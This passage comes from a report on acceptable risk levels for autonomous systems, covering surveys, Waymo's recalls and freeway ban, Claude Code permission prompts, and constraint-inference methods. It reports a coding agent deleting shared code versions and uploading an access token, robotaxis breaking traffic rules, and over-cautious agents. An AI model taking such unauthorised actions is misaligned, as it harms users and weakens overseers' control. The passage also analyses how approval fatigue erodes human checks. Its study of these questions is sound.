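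The third experiment casts doubt on this explanation. Telling people about the bias lowered their ratings of their own driving by about 12 percentage points, and they then demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. In one of Liu, Wang and Vincent's experiments, 292 Chinese students accepted less risk from a self-driving taxi than from an equally safe human driver. Overconfidence in their own driving can hardly explain this, because 207 of them had no driving experience.

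Distrust of machines is a better explanation for the gap. The Chinese students' lower trust in the self-driving taxi statistically accounted for much of their lower acceptance of its risks, and a similar experiment in Korea had the same result. People may also react especially badly when something that should protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working, while the second had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first, although its total chance of failure was about twice as high. People who feel the same way about cars may prefer a higher risk from human drivers to a lower risk from software.

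Shariff and colleagues call these reactions biases, but some of the demand for extra safety may be reasonable. A passenger who gives up control can no longer slow down when something looks wrong, and may want a safer car in return.

The surveys also don't require respondents to give anything up for more caution. Moving a slider from 50% to 90% doesn't make the ride slower or more expensive, so a respondent has little reason to stop. On the trade-off curve, people are choosing a cost limit without seeing how much reward it gives up. Fox-Glassman and Weber did remind participants that safety "improvements come at a price", using lower speed limits as an example, but participants didn't have to accept any such trade-off themselves. Safety may seem less urgent when it has to compete with other aims. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that many of 1,000 people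 in a representative British survey did not choose road safety when asked for their top two priorities.

A better survey would ask people to choose between rides that differ in both risk and journey time. Passengers in the driving simulators preferred cautious styles, but they were not in a hurry, so their preference may not show how much extra journey time they would accept for a safer ride.

### From a survey answer to a cost limit

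To use a survey answer in training, an engineer has to convert it into an expected cost per episode. Suppose an episode is one trip and a death has a cost of 1. If b is the number of deaths per mile with human drivers, m the multiple people demand and L the length of the trip in miles, the limit is

$$d = \frac{b}{m}\,L.$$

South Korea's 85 deaths per million people per year provide a starting point, but the engineer also needs to know how far vehicles travel. Suppose, for illustration, that they cover 5,000 miles per inhabitant each year. Human driving then causes

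$$b = \frac{85}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 5{,}000} = 1.7 \times 10^{-8}$$

deaths per mile, or 0.017 per million miles. If people want self-driving cars to be five times as safe, the rate falls to 0.0034 per million miles. For a 10-mile trip, d is 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one death in about 29 million trips.

| Standard for a 10-mile trip | Limit d (deaths per trip) | Trips per death |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 million |
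| 10% safer | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 million |
| Five times as safe | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 29 million |
| Rate acceptable to half of the Korean participants | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 227 million |

The last two limits come from the same survey, but one is nearly eight times stricter than the other. The engineer has to decide whether people want a limit set relative to human driving or an absolute one.

The conversion also assumes that risk is proportional to distance and that the national average applies to the roads where the car will drive. A robotaxi that stays on slow city streets faces different dangers from a car on a motorway. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a car that matches it is less safe than a careful human. A multiple for deaths may not apply to minor crashes, for which Liu and colleagues found lower multiples.

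People might also give a different answer if researchers described the risk per trip. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argue in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* that the danger of a single trip may be too small to worry motorists, which would help explain why many did not wear seat belts. One death in 29 million trips sounds negligible, but someone who makes 500 such trips a year for 50 years has about one chance in 1,200 of being on a trip that kills somebody.

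Deaths are too rare for an agent to learn from directly. A fleet would have to drive about 880 million miles without a death just to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit of 0.0034 deaths per million miles. Engineers therefore need a more frequent warning sign, such as near misses. If one near miss in 100,000 led to a death, the limit would be 0.0034 near misses per trip; if one in 10,000 did, the limit would be 0.00034. An error in this ratio could easily matter more than the difference between a multiple of four and a multiple of five.

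### Who should choose

The survey respondents mostly answered as potential passengers, but a car can also hit people outside it. The delivery robot from the theory of trade-off curves shows why this matters. Its fast route, through a busy yard, had a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and its slow route had a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. Suppose that each unit of cost does harm worth 2 units of reward, that its owner bears a quarter of this harm, and that people in the yard bear the rest. If the owner keeps all of the reward, the options are worth:

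| Option | To the owner | To people in the yard | To everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Slow route | 5.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner would choose the fast route and the people in the yard would keep the robot in its depot, but the slow route is best for everyone taken together.

The argument for letting users choose is that they know how much a delay matters to them. Preferences varied widely in the robot experiments, so any single limit will be too strict for some people and too loose for others. Users who find automated cars too slow may also keep driving themselves, which could be more dangerous for everyone. This argument is convincing when the user bears nearly all of the risk. On a public road, the problem of the robot's owner arises again, because a passenger in a hurry gains all of the time saved while a cyclist who never agreed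 to the choice bears part of the danger.

A regulator can take both groups into account. Participants in the British workshops wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, because they did not trust manufacturers to assess themselves. An operator that sets its own limit knows its system better than a regulator does, but also profits from faster trips and earlier deployment. One participant feared that companies would start with high standards and let them slip once people were hooked.

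But regulators can be too cautious, because they don't suffer the consequences of delay. *Risk within reason* makes a similar point about the public, warning that extravagance is likely when those who bear a risk don't share the cost of reducing it. It adds that society often gives too much weight to the risks of action compared with inaction, and to risks from new technologies. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that rules based on an absolute idea of safety could keep automated vehicles off the road.

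In a report cited by Shariff and colleagues, Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated that introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that crashes involving these early cars could provoke a backlash and discourage people from using them. The estimate therefore depends on whether the public would accept a car that is only slightly safer, and their surveys suggest that most people would not.

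Bystanders may not always be the strictest group. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a survey in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists already face danger from human drivers, so they may have more to gain from replacing them.

As a compromise, a regulator could set a minimum level of safety and let users choose anything safer. In a constrained Markov decision process, the regulator would set the highest permitted value of the limit d, and each user could choose a lower value. Passengers who are nervous or in no hurry could have a gentler ride, and nobody could choose a faster ride that endangered cyclists beyond the legal limit. The minimum would have to apply to each setting separately, because if it applied only to the fleet's average, cautious passengers'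 safer rides would allow others to ride less safely than the minimum.

This arrangement assumes that a more cautious setting never hurts anyone else, but it can. Rural drivers in the British workshops said that automated cars should not be so cautious that they frustrate other road users. Some participants worried that rigid rule-following could provoke other drivers into unsafe behaviour. A passenger who chooses a very slow setting may feel safer while a queue forms behind the car and another driver attempts a dangerous overtake. A regulator might therefore have to limit caution as well, or count the harm and delay that a slow car causes others.

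## What deployed robotaxis and coding agents show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. For years people complained that its cars were too timid, and in 2025 the company said it was making them more assertive. In November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways after several drove into roadworks. Software developers who use AI agents that ask permission before acting have had to decide many times a day whether to keep checking the agents' work, and many have stopped.

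The evidence in this section comes from company figures, regulatory filings and news reports. It is weaker than an experiment's because nobody randomly assigned these drivers and developers to different levels of caution, but it involves real delays and real people at risk.

### From timid to "confidently assertive"

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to let the other driver go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. Jennifer Jeffries, a resident who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Until recently, she did not take Waymos downtown.

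Some Waymo trips were slow because the cars weren't allowed on freeways, rather than because of how they drove. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, before Waymo had freeway approval, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained that its cars took longer to cross the city than a normal taxi.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. In his example, a delivery truck blocks the lane beside a double yellow line, and drivers must not cross the line or obstruct traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

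A car that waits behind the truck is over-conservative if it can see that the oncoming lane is empty, because it loses several minutes and prevents almost no harm. It may have a safe path that its rules forbid, whereas the robots that froze in crowds did so because every path looked dangerous. Letting the car pass in these conditions moves it closer to the trade-off curve. If it also pulls out when its view is blocked, it saves more time but increases the danger to oncoming traffic.

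The people Bindley interviewed disagreed about the new driving style, partly depending on where they encountered it. Jeffries, a passenger, now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as Uber drivers, though they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was still on a crosswalk when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate behind him, and he preferred the older, stricter style. Cossette Drossler did not want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stopped completely on an empty street, but she did not entirely trust the cars to judge when skipping the stop was safe.

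Bindley also collected reports of traffic violations. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. Another left a four-way stop with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Drossler had heard of one that rolled through an intersection, although Waymo said it designs its cars to stop fully. Without a count of how often the older software did the same things, these few incidents cannot show that violations became more common.

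Police in California could not ticket a car that had no driver until 2026, when new state rules allowed it (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Emergency officials can now also tell a company to move its cars out of an area within two minutes.

Neither Ludwick's remarks nor Waymo's recall filings describe how the company changed its cars' driving style. Its engineers could have used reinforcement learning that weighed reward against safety differently, training on recordings of bolder human drivers, or hand-written rules. It is therefore unclear how much of the cars' caution comes from reinforcement learning. The cars' record is still evidence of how passengers, bystanders and regulators respond when a deployed system becomes more or less cautious.

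### School buses and roadworks

Since December 2025, Waymo has filed several safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so it carries out these recalls itself by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out |
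| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow down and then drive into standing water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could respond wrongly to police directing traffic by hand |

In the school-bus case, a feature meant to keep traffic moving overrode a safety rule. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software is designed not to block priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025 the company released a new version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this and no collisions.

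The new version reached most cars in mid-September 2025, the same month as some of the bold driving that Bindley describes, but this timing does not show that the assertive style caused the school-bus violations. Waymo's report attributes the violations to the change in prediction and does not mention driving style. The feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses also existed before the fault.

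Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to prioritize staying stopped for school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

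On freeways, Waymo's cars may have driven into one danger because they were too cautious about another. Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" when their car went through cones and sped away from police.

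In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible causes. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

A made-up example shows how the second fault could work. Suppose a car is in an open freeway lane next to a row of cones. Its software assigns an estimated penalty of 3 to staying in the lane, because of a hazard ahead, and 1 to driving between the cones, so the car drives between the cones. If the software assigned the roadworks a penalty of 6, because of the people working there, the car would stay in its lane and perhaps brake. Making the car more cautious about everything would not help, because doubling both estimates to 6 and 2 would still lead it to choose the roadworks. To correct the choice, engineers have to change the penalty for one danger relative to the other.

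Waymo's remedy included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

The incidents continued in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall papers that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. The last three incidents came after a software update on 6 November that was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

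In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, for example while a crew clears debris. Most human drivers who have never seen one would slow down and stay behind.

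The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In a statement published in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. The DMV also said these incidents came after the restrictions and fixes introduced in the spring.

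Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 19 November it filed the two recalls in the table. It had already updated the software for hand-directed traffic after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. It was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes.

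Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. The DMV has given no date for lifting it.

### A low crash rate and a freeway ban

Waymo also publishes figures that suggest its cars are far safer than human drivers. According to Potter, the latest figures are 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. After the school-bus incidents, Waymo's chief safety officer cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

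The survey respondents in China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe as human drivers. By its own account, Waymo has already passed that level, but its figures count injuries, while the surveys asked about deaths, which are much harder to measure. Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. That is about a fifth of the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to prove that it met the limit derived from the Korean survey.

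A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that serious crashes did not become more common as the cars became more assertive. Bindley reported in December 2025 that Waymo's cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles. By June 2026 the company claimed a 13-fold reduction over 170 million. If human drivers had one serious crash per million miles, Waymo's cars would have had 9 in the first 100 million miles and about 13 in all 170 million. That leaves about 4 in the last 70 million miles, where human drivers would have had 70. The reduction over those miles would be 94%, slightly larger than the earlier 91%.

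This calculation is fragile because it assumes that both figures covered all the miles driven to date and used the same comparison with human drivers. Waymo also entered new cities and changed its software many times, so a low crash rate may reflect easier roads or other improvements. Still, these figures show no sign that serious crashes became more frequent.

Waymo's crash record and California's ban are compatible because the record counts only crashes, while the DMV acted on the danger to workers before anyone was hurt. A car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone, or passes a school bus when no child is crossing, adds nothing to that count. If engineers trained an agent with a cost function that counted only collisions, most of the events behind these recalls would have a cost of zero.

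Waymo's averages may also be weak evidence about freeway safety, because most of its miles probably came from ordinary streets. The company had offered freeway rides for only a year, with interruptions, and in only five of its markets. A fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle one kind of road badly, just as a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still be dangerous in its worst tenth of episodes.

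Keeping the cars off freeways removes that danger but makes trips across town slow again. Some passengers will probably take human-driven taxis on the freeway instead. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how Waymo's freeway record compares with that of human drivers, including the risk to road workers. The company's overall figures are not enough to determine this.

### Coding agents that ask before acting

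Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on its user's computer, so its mistakes can do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several such mistakes from the company's log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

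To prevent such accidents, Claude Code for a long time asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. This caution takes up the user's time and attention, but the agent does the work once the user approves, whereas a chatbot that refuses a question leaves the user without an answer.

These permission prompts came from a rule in the program around the model, and users could change that rule. The prompts did not depend on what the model had learned, by reinforcement learning or otherwise. The data therefore show how people respond to a fixed level of caution and how they adjust it when they can.

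Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company had earlier given a figure of 93%. But when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time.

Many users reduced the number of prompts or turned them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at least once turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

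Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. A user who is tired of approving routine tests written in Python might tell the agent never to ask about Python again. That rule removes hundreds of pointless prompts, but it also removes the prompt before a Python program that can delete files or send them to a stranger.

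### How extra prompts can reduce safety

People who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In a group of 1,053 paid testers who each saw one planted dangerous command, about 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Even careful users can have good reason to approve commands without reading them. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes 10 seconds to read. A user then spends 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, reading for every dangerous command that appears. If the damage would take less than 28 hours to repair, a user who considers only their own time is better off clicking "approve" without looking. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the break-even point falls to under three hours, and reading is much easier to justify.

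A coding agent's approval prompts look alike whether the command is harmless or dangerous. Users learn that the right answer is nearly always yes, and they have no cue to slow down when it is no. Adding prompts for another kind of low-risk command makes this worse, because a smaller share of the prompts then deserve attention.

The share of dangerous actions that a user stops is

$$S = (1 - q)\,c\,a,$$

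where q is the share of dangerous actions that come up while the prompts are switched off, c is the share of the rest that trigger a prompt, and a is the chance that the user notices the danger and says no. A more cautious design raises c, but it can also lower a and raise q.

| Design (invented figures) | Prompts off, q | Dangerous actions that trigger a prompt, c | User notices, a | Dangerous actions stopped, S |
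|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only about the riskiest actions | 5% | 70% | 40% | 27% |
| Asks about every action | 25% | 100% | 10% | 7.5% |

In this example, the agent that asks about everything lets through more harm and interrupts the user more. It appears safer because every dangerous action requires a prompt while the safeguard is on. This is worse than ordinary over-conservatism, which does not add danger. The agent would be both safer and faster if it asked less often.

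The real values of these quantities are unknown, and prompting less often does not always help. If the designers misjudge which actions are risky, c could fall so far that the narrower design stops fewer dangerous actions. The argument supports removing prompts that rarely reveal a problem, if someone can identify them.

It also exposes a gap in the theory of agents that ask for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove a guarantee that compares the agent with its mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor has stopped reading the questions. An agent that needs many answers early on could exhaust its mentor before learning enough to stop asking.

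In McPherson and colleagues' experiment, extra caution helped the people supervising robot teams because it required no action from them. A permission prompt, however, interrupts the user even when the agent's next action is harmless.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Users who approve 97% of commands may still be reading them. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Some of the rejected 3% may have been safe too, because people also reject commands that are unhelpful.

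The contrast with plans shows that users do not approve everything the agent proposes, but it has the same weakness. A plan involves many choices about how to do the work, and a user can reject it for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. A single command usually gives users less to disagree with, so they might approve commands more often than plans even if they read both with equal care.

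The approval rate also leaves out everyone who had switched the prompts off. These people were probably the least interested in reading them, so the rate across all users might have been higher than 97%. But some of them may have been working on throwaway projects, where switching the prompts off is reasonable because nothing can go badly wrong. The published figures do not separate these users from those who switched the prompts off while working on a company's live database.

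All of these figures come from Anthropic, which published the 97% figure while announcing that it would stop asking about each action by default on several of its plans. It therefore had a reason to present the prompts as ineffective. Its users had also chosen to work with a coding agent, so they may tolerate more risk than most people. The figures cover experienced computer users in one product and cannot show how a patient or a bank customer would respond to an agent that kept asking for permission.

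### Watching instead of approving

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. According to Blockchain News's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By the time users had completed 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work after one user message) compared with 5% for new users. New users seem to have less reason to interrupt because they check each step before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the higher rate as a sign that users get better at judging when to intervene.

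This is plausible, but an agent that works for longer without approval also has more opportunities to go wrong, which would increase interruptions even if users' judgement stayed the same. Nobody has reported how many of the interruptions were needless.

Not every user necessarily became more trusting. Anthropic notes that the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while more nervous users may have given up earlier. Anthropic also acknowledges that manual approval was the default, so some of the shift toward automatic approval may come from people gradually changing the settings to what they had always wanted.

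The longest periods of unattended work also grew, with the 99.9th percentile of turn length rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which fits a gradual growth of trust better than a sudden improvement in ability. Anthropic concludes that users still give its models less freedom than the models could handle, partly because models in outside tests completed tasks that would take a person about five hours. As Anthropic notes, those tests measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. A model that finishes a five-hour task in 30 minutes would need to work unattended for only 30 minutes.

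Claude Code also stops to ask questions when a task is unclear. On complex tasks, it does so more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch. These questions are less likely to cause approval fatigue than a prompt before every command, because Claude Code asks them more often when the work is harder and the user's answer is more likely to matter.

Watching and interrupting works best when users can undo what the agent has done. Most actions in Anthropic's data were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending a message to someone outside the organisation. A user who notices a bad edit late can still restore the file, but only a check before sending can stop a bad message from reaching a customer.

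## Methods that learn the acceptable level from people

Claude Code's users could change how often it asked for permission. Most safe reinforcement learning agents lack this setting because a designer picks the cost limit d before training. Constraint inference replaces the designer's guess with evidence from people, such as how they do the task themselves or which of two runs they call safer. This evidence never fully determines the constraint, and a method that infers the rest badly can make an agent as slow as a badly chosen limit would.

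### What one choice reveals

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot picks d = 1, the kink in its trade-off curve. We can infer from the slopes on either side only that v, the reward the owner would give up to avoid one unit of cost, is between 4/3 and 6.

Owners at opposite ends of this range want different routes once the robot moves to another yard. Suppose the second yard is quieter, so the fast route has a cost of 3 instead of 4. An owner with v = 1.5 prefers the fast route, valuing it at 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and the slow one at 4.5. An owner with v = 5 prefers the slow route, valuing it at 1 and the fast one at −5. Both would have picked d = 1 in the first yard, so a program that kept this limit in the second would be too cautious for the first owner. A second choice helps narrow the range, because an owner who picks the fast route in the quieter yard must have a v below 2.

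### What each kind of signal adds

People rarely see a trade-off curve, so researchers rely on other signals. The table shows how each signal applies to the robot in the first yard.

| Signal | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The owner steers the robot along the slow route | The slow route is acceptable | Whether the fast route is unacceptable or just less familiar |
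| Safety comparison | "The slow trip was safer" | The fast trip has the higher cost | How much higher, and whether either trip is acceptable |
| Overall comparison | "I prefer the slow trip" | v is above 4/3 | How far above |
| Safe/unsafe label | "The slow trip was safe, the fast one unsafe" | The most the owner accepts on one trip is at least 1 and below 4 | What average the owner would accept |
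| Intervention | The owner stops the robot at the yard gate | The owner expected trouble | Whether the owner dislikes risk or underrates the brakes |
| Chosen setting | The owner picks d = 1 | v is between 4/3 and 6 | Where in that range |

Overall comparisons can narrow the range quickly if a program chooses the questions well. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) assumes that a person scores a run by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the ratios between the weights. For the robot, that ratio is v. The paper's program chooses questions for which either answer would rule out as many candidate weights as possible. With v between 4/3 and 6, it might ask whether the owner would accept one more unit of cost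 for 3.67 more units of reward. Five consistent answers to such questions would shrink the range's width from 4.67 to about 0.15.

Safe/unsafe labels have a different weakness because each one describes a single trip, while d limits the average cost over many trips. With a limit of 2, the robot's best policy takes the fast route on one trip in three. An owner who calls any trip with a cost above 2 unsafe would object to every fast trip, even though the policy meets the limit.

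When a person intervenes depends on both their tolerance for risk and their beliefs about the machine. One supervisor in McPherson and colleagues' experiment acted as if the robots needed a third more room to turn than they really did. That supervisor may have disliked risk or misjudged how sharply the robots could turn.

### From comparisons and labels to a constraint

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* presents PbCRL, a method that requires a judgment of which run is safer in each pair of recorded runs, and a label for whether each run is safe. A neural network learns a cost for every step, and Ĉ(τ) is the sum of these costs over run τ. Like Safe RLHF, PbCRL uses the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons. The probability that an annotator calls run τ₁ safer than run τ₂ is σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)), where σ again converts a number into a probability.

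Training adjusts the learned costs until these probabilities fit the answers. The probabilities depend only on the differences between costs, so costs of 1, 3 and 8 fit exactly as well as −4, −2 and 3. Comparisons alone therefore can't show which runs are acceptable, however many are collected.

Like Safe RLHF, PbCRL uses labels of whether a run is acceptable to set the missing zero point of the learned cost. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0. Acceptable runs should then get learned costs of zero or less, and the agent trains to keep its average learned cost at or below zero.

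This average can be wrong even if the model ranks and labels every run correctly. Suppose the true limit is 20, and nine runs have a cost of 15 while one has a cost of 80. The average is 21.5, so the policy breaks the limit. If the model gives each of the nine safe runs a cost of −0.5 and the bad run a cost of 4, it ranks and labels them all correctly, but the average learned cost is −0.05, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Training hardly pushes the bad run's cost above 4, because at that cost the model already predicts an "unsafe" label with 98% probability.

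Very bad runs are common in robot tasks, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another soon after. PbCRL therefore adds a "dead zone", which replaces σ(Ĉ(τ)) with σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ) for unsafe runs, where δ is positive. Training then pushes the costs of unsafe runs further above zero. If the bad run in the example had a cost of 5 instead of 4, the average would be 0.05, and the agent would have to be more careful.

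The paper proves that a dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost than the same training without one. This does not show that the increase is the right size. In a simulated navigation task called Goal, where the true limit was 20, the width of the dead zone acted as another caution setting:

| Dead zone δ | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 | 28.05 |
| 0.1 | 24.79 | 27.46 |
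| 1 | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| 2 | 22.51 | 16.49 |

The researchers could see that 1 was the best of these values because they knew the true costs, which a designer with only people's answers wouldn't know. PbCRL partly deals with this by collecting more labels while the agent trains, and adjusting δ when the share of runs that the model predicts to be unsafe differs from the share labelled unsafe. On Goal, the extra labels and adjustments reduced the cost from 22.70 to 18.50 and the return from 24.79 to 23.41. But matching these shares can't correct an underestimate of how bad the unsafe runs are. In the ten-run example, the model predicts one unsafe run and the labels also show one, so δ wouldn't change.

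A last component favours cost models that give different runs clearly different costs, which gives the agent more information about how to improve. Without it, the final return on Goal was 20.7 instead of 23.4, at almost the same true cost. With ten times the chosen weight on this component, the return was 6.5.

### The same limit on different tasks

PbCRL's designers compared it with three other methods. The first received the true cost function and limit. The second, an earlier method called RLSF, received the true limit but learned which steps were unsafe. The third used the standard comparison model without a dead zone. The table gives each method's return, with its true cost in brackets.

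| Task and limit | Known cost | PbCRL | RLSF | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.50 (20.70) | 23.41 (18.50) | 5.78 (8.20) | 24.26 (26.97) |
| Push, 35 | 4.77 (36.17) | 3.20 (34.86) | 1.07 (20.05) | 4.09 (41.85) |
| Push, 20 | 1.81 (19.82) | 1.77 (20.66) | 0.73 (14.42) | 1.90 (28.21) |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 (38.25) | 8.73 (37.51) | −2.01 (4.26) | 9.01 (50.78) |
| Button, 20 | 2.62 (18.50) | 1.78 (19.10) | −2.73 (3.37) | 1.97 (25.72) |

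On the Goal task, PbCRL earned almost as much reward as the agent that knew the true cost, while RLSF earned a quarter as much. The true cost of RLSF's final policy was 8.20, less than half the limit of 20, but its learned cost model estimated 89.52. Because the estimate was far over the limit, training kept pushing the agent to be more cautious. A badly learned cost function can thus produce more caution than anyone asked for, which can be mistaken for a user's preference.

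The comparison was somewhat unfair to RLSF, which is known to work less well when people judge long stretches of behaviour, as they would have to here. Still, the result shows that a cost model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the agent trained with it will perform. On Goal, RLSF's model judged 83% of runs correctly, the standard model 85% and PbCRL's 87%. Yet one of the resulting agents hardly did its task, another exceeded the limit by a third, and the last did well.

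The rows with a limit of 20 for Push and Button come from a test that used this limit for every task. Returns on Push and Button fell sharply for every method, including the one given the true cost, so errors in learning people's limits can't be the main cause. In three running tasks, raising the limit from its original 5 to 20 increased the return of the agent given the true cost by only 1% to 7%. How much the same limit restricts an agent can therefore vary greatly between tasks.

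The researchers conclude that limits should rise with a task's difficulty so that a benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a harder task is not in itself a reason for someone standing near the robot to accept more collisions. A limit learned from people in an easy task might leave the robot almost useless in a hard one, and only those people can say whether they would rather accept more risk or do without the robot.

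### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstration shows one acceptable way to do a task, but not why the demonstrator avoided the alternatives. A driver who never uses a side street may think it is dangerous, or may have no need for it. An agent that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous will be too cautious.

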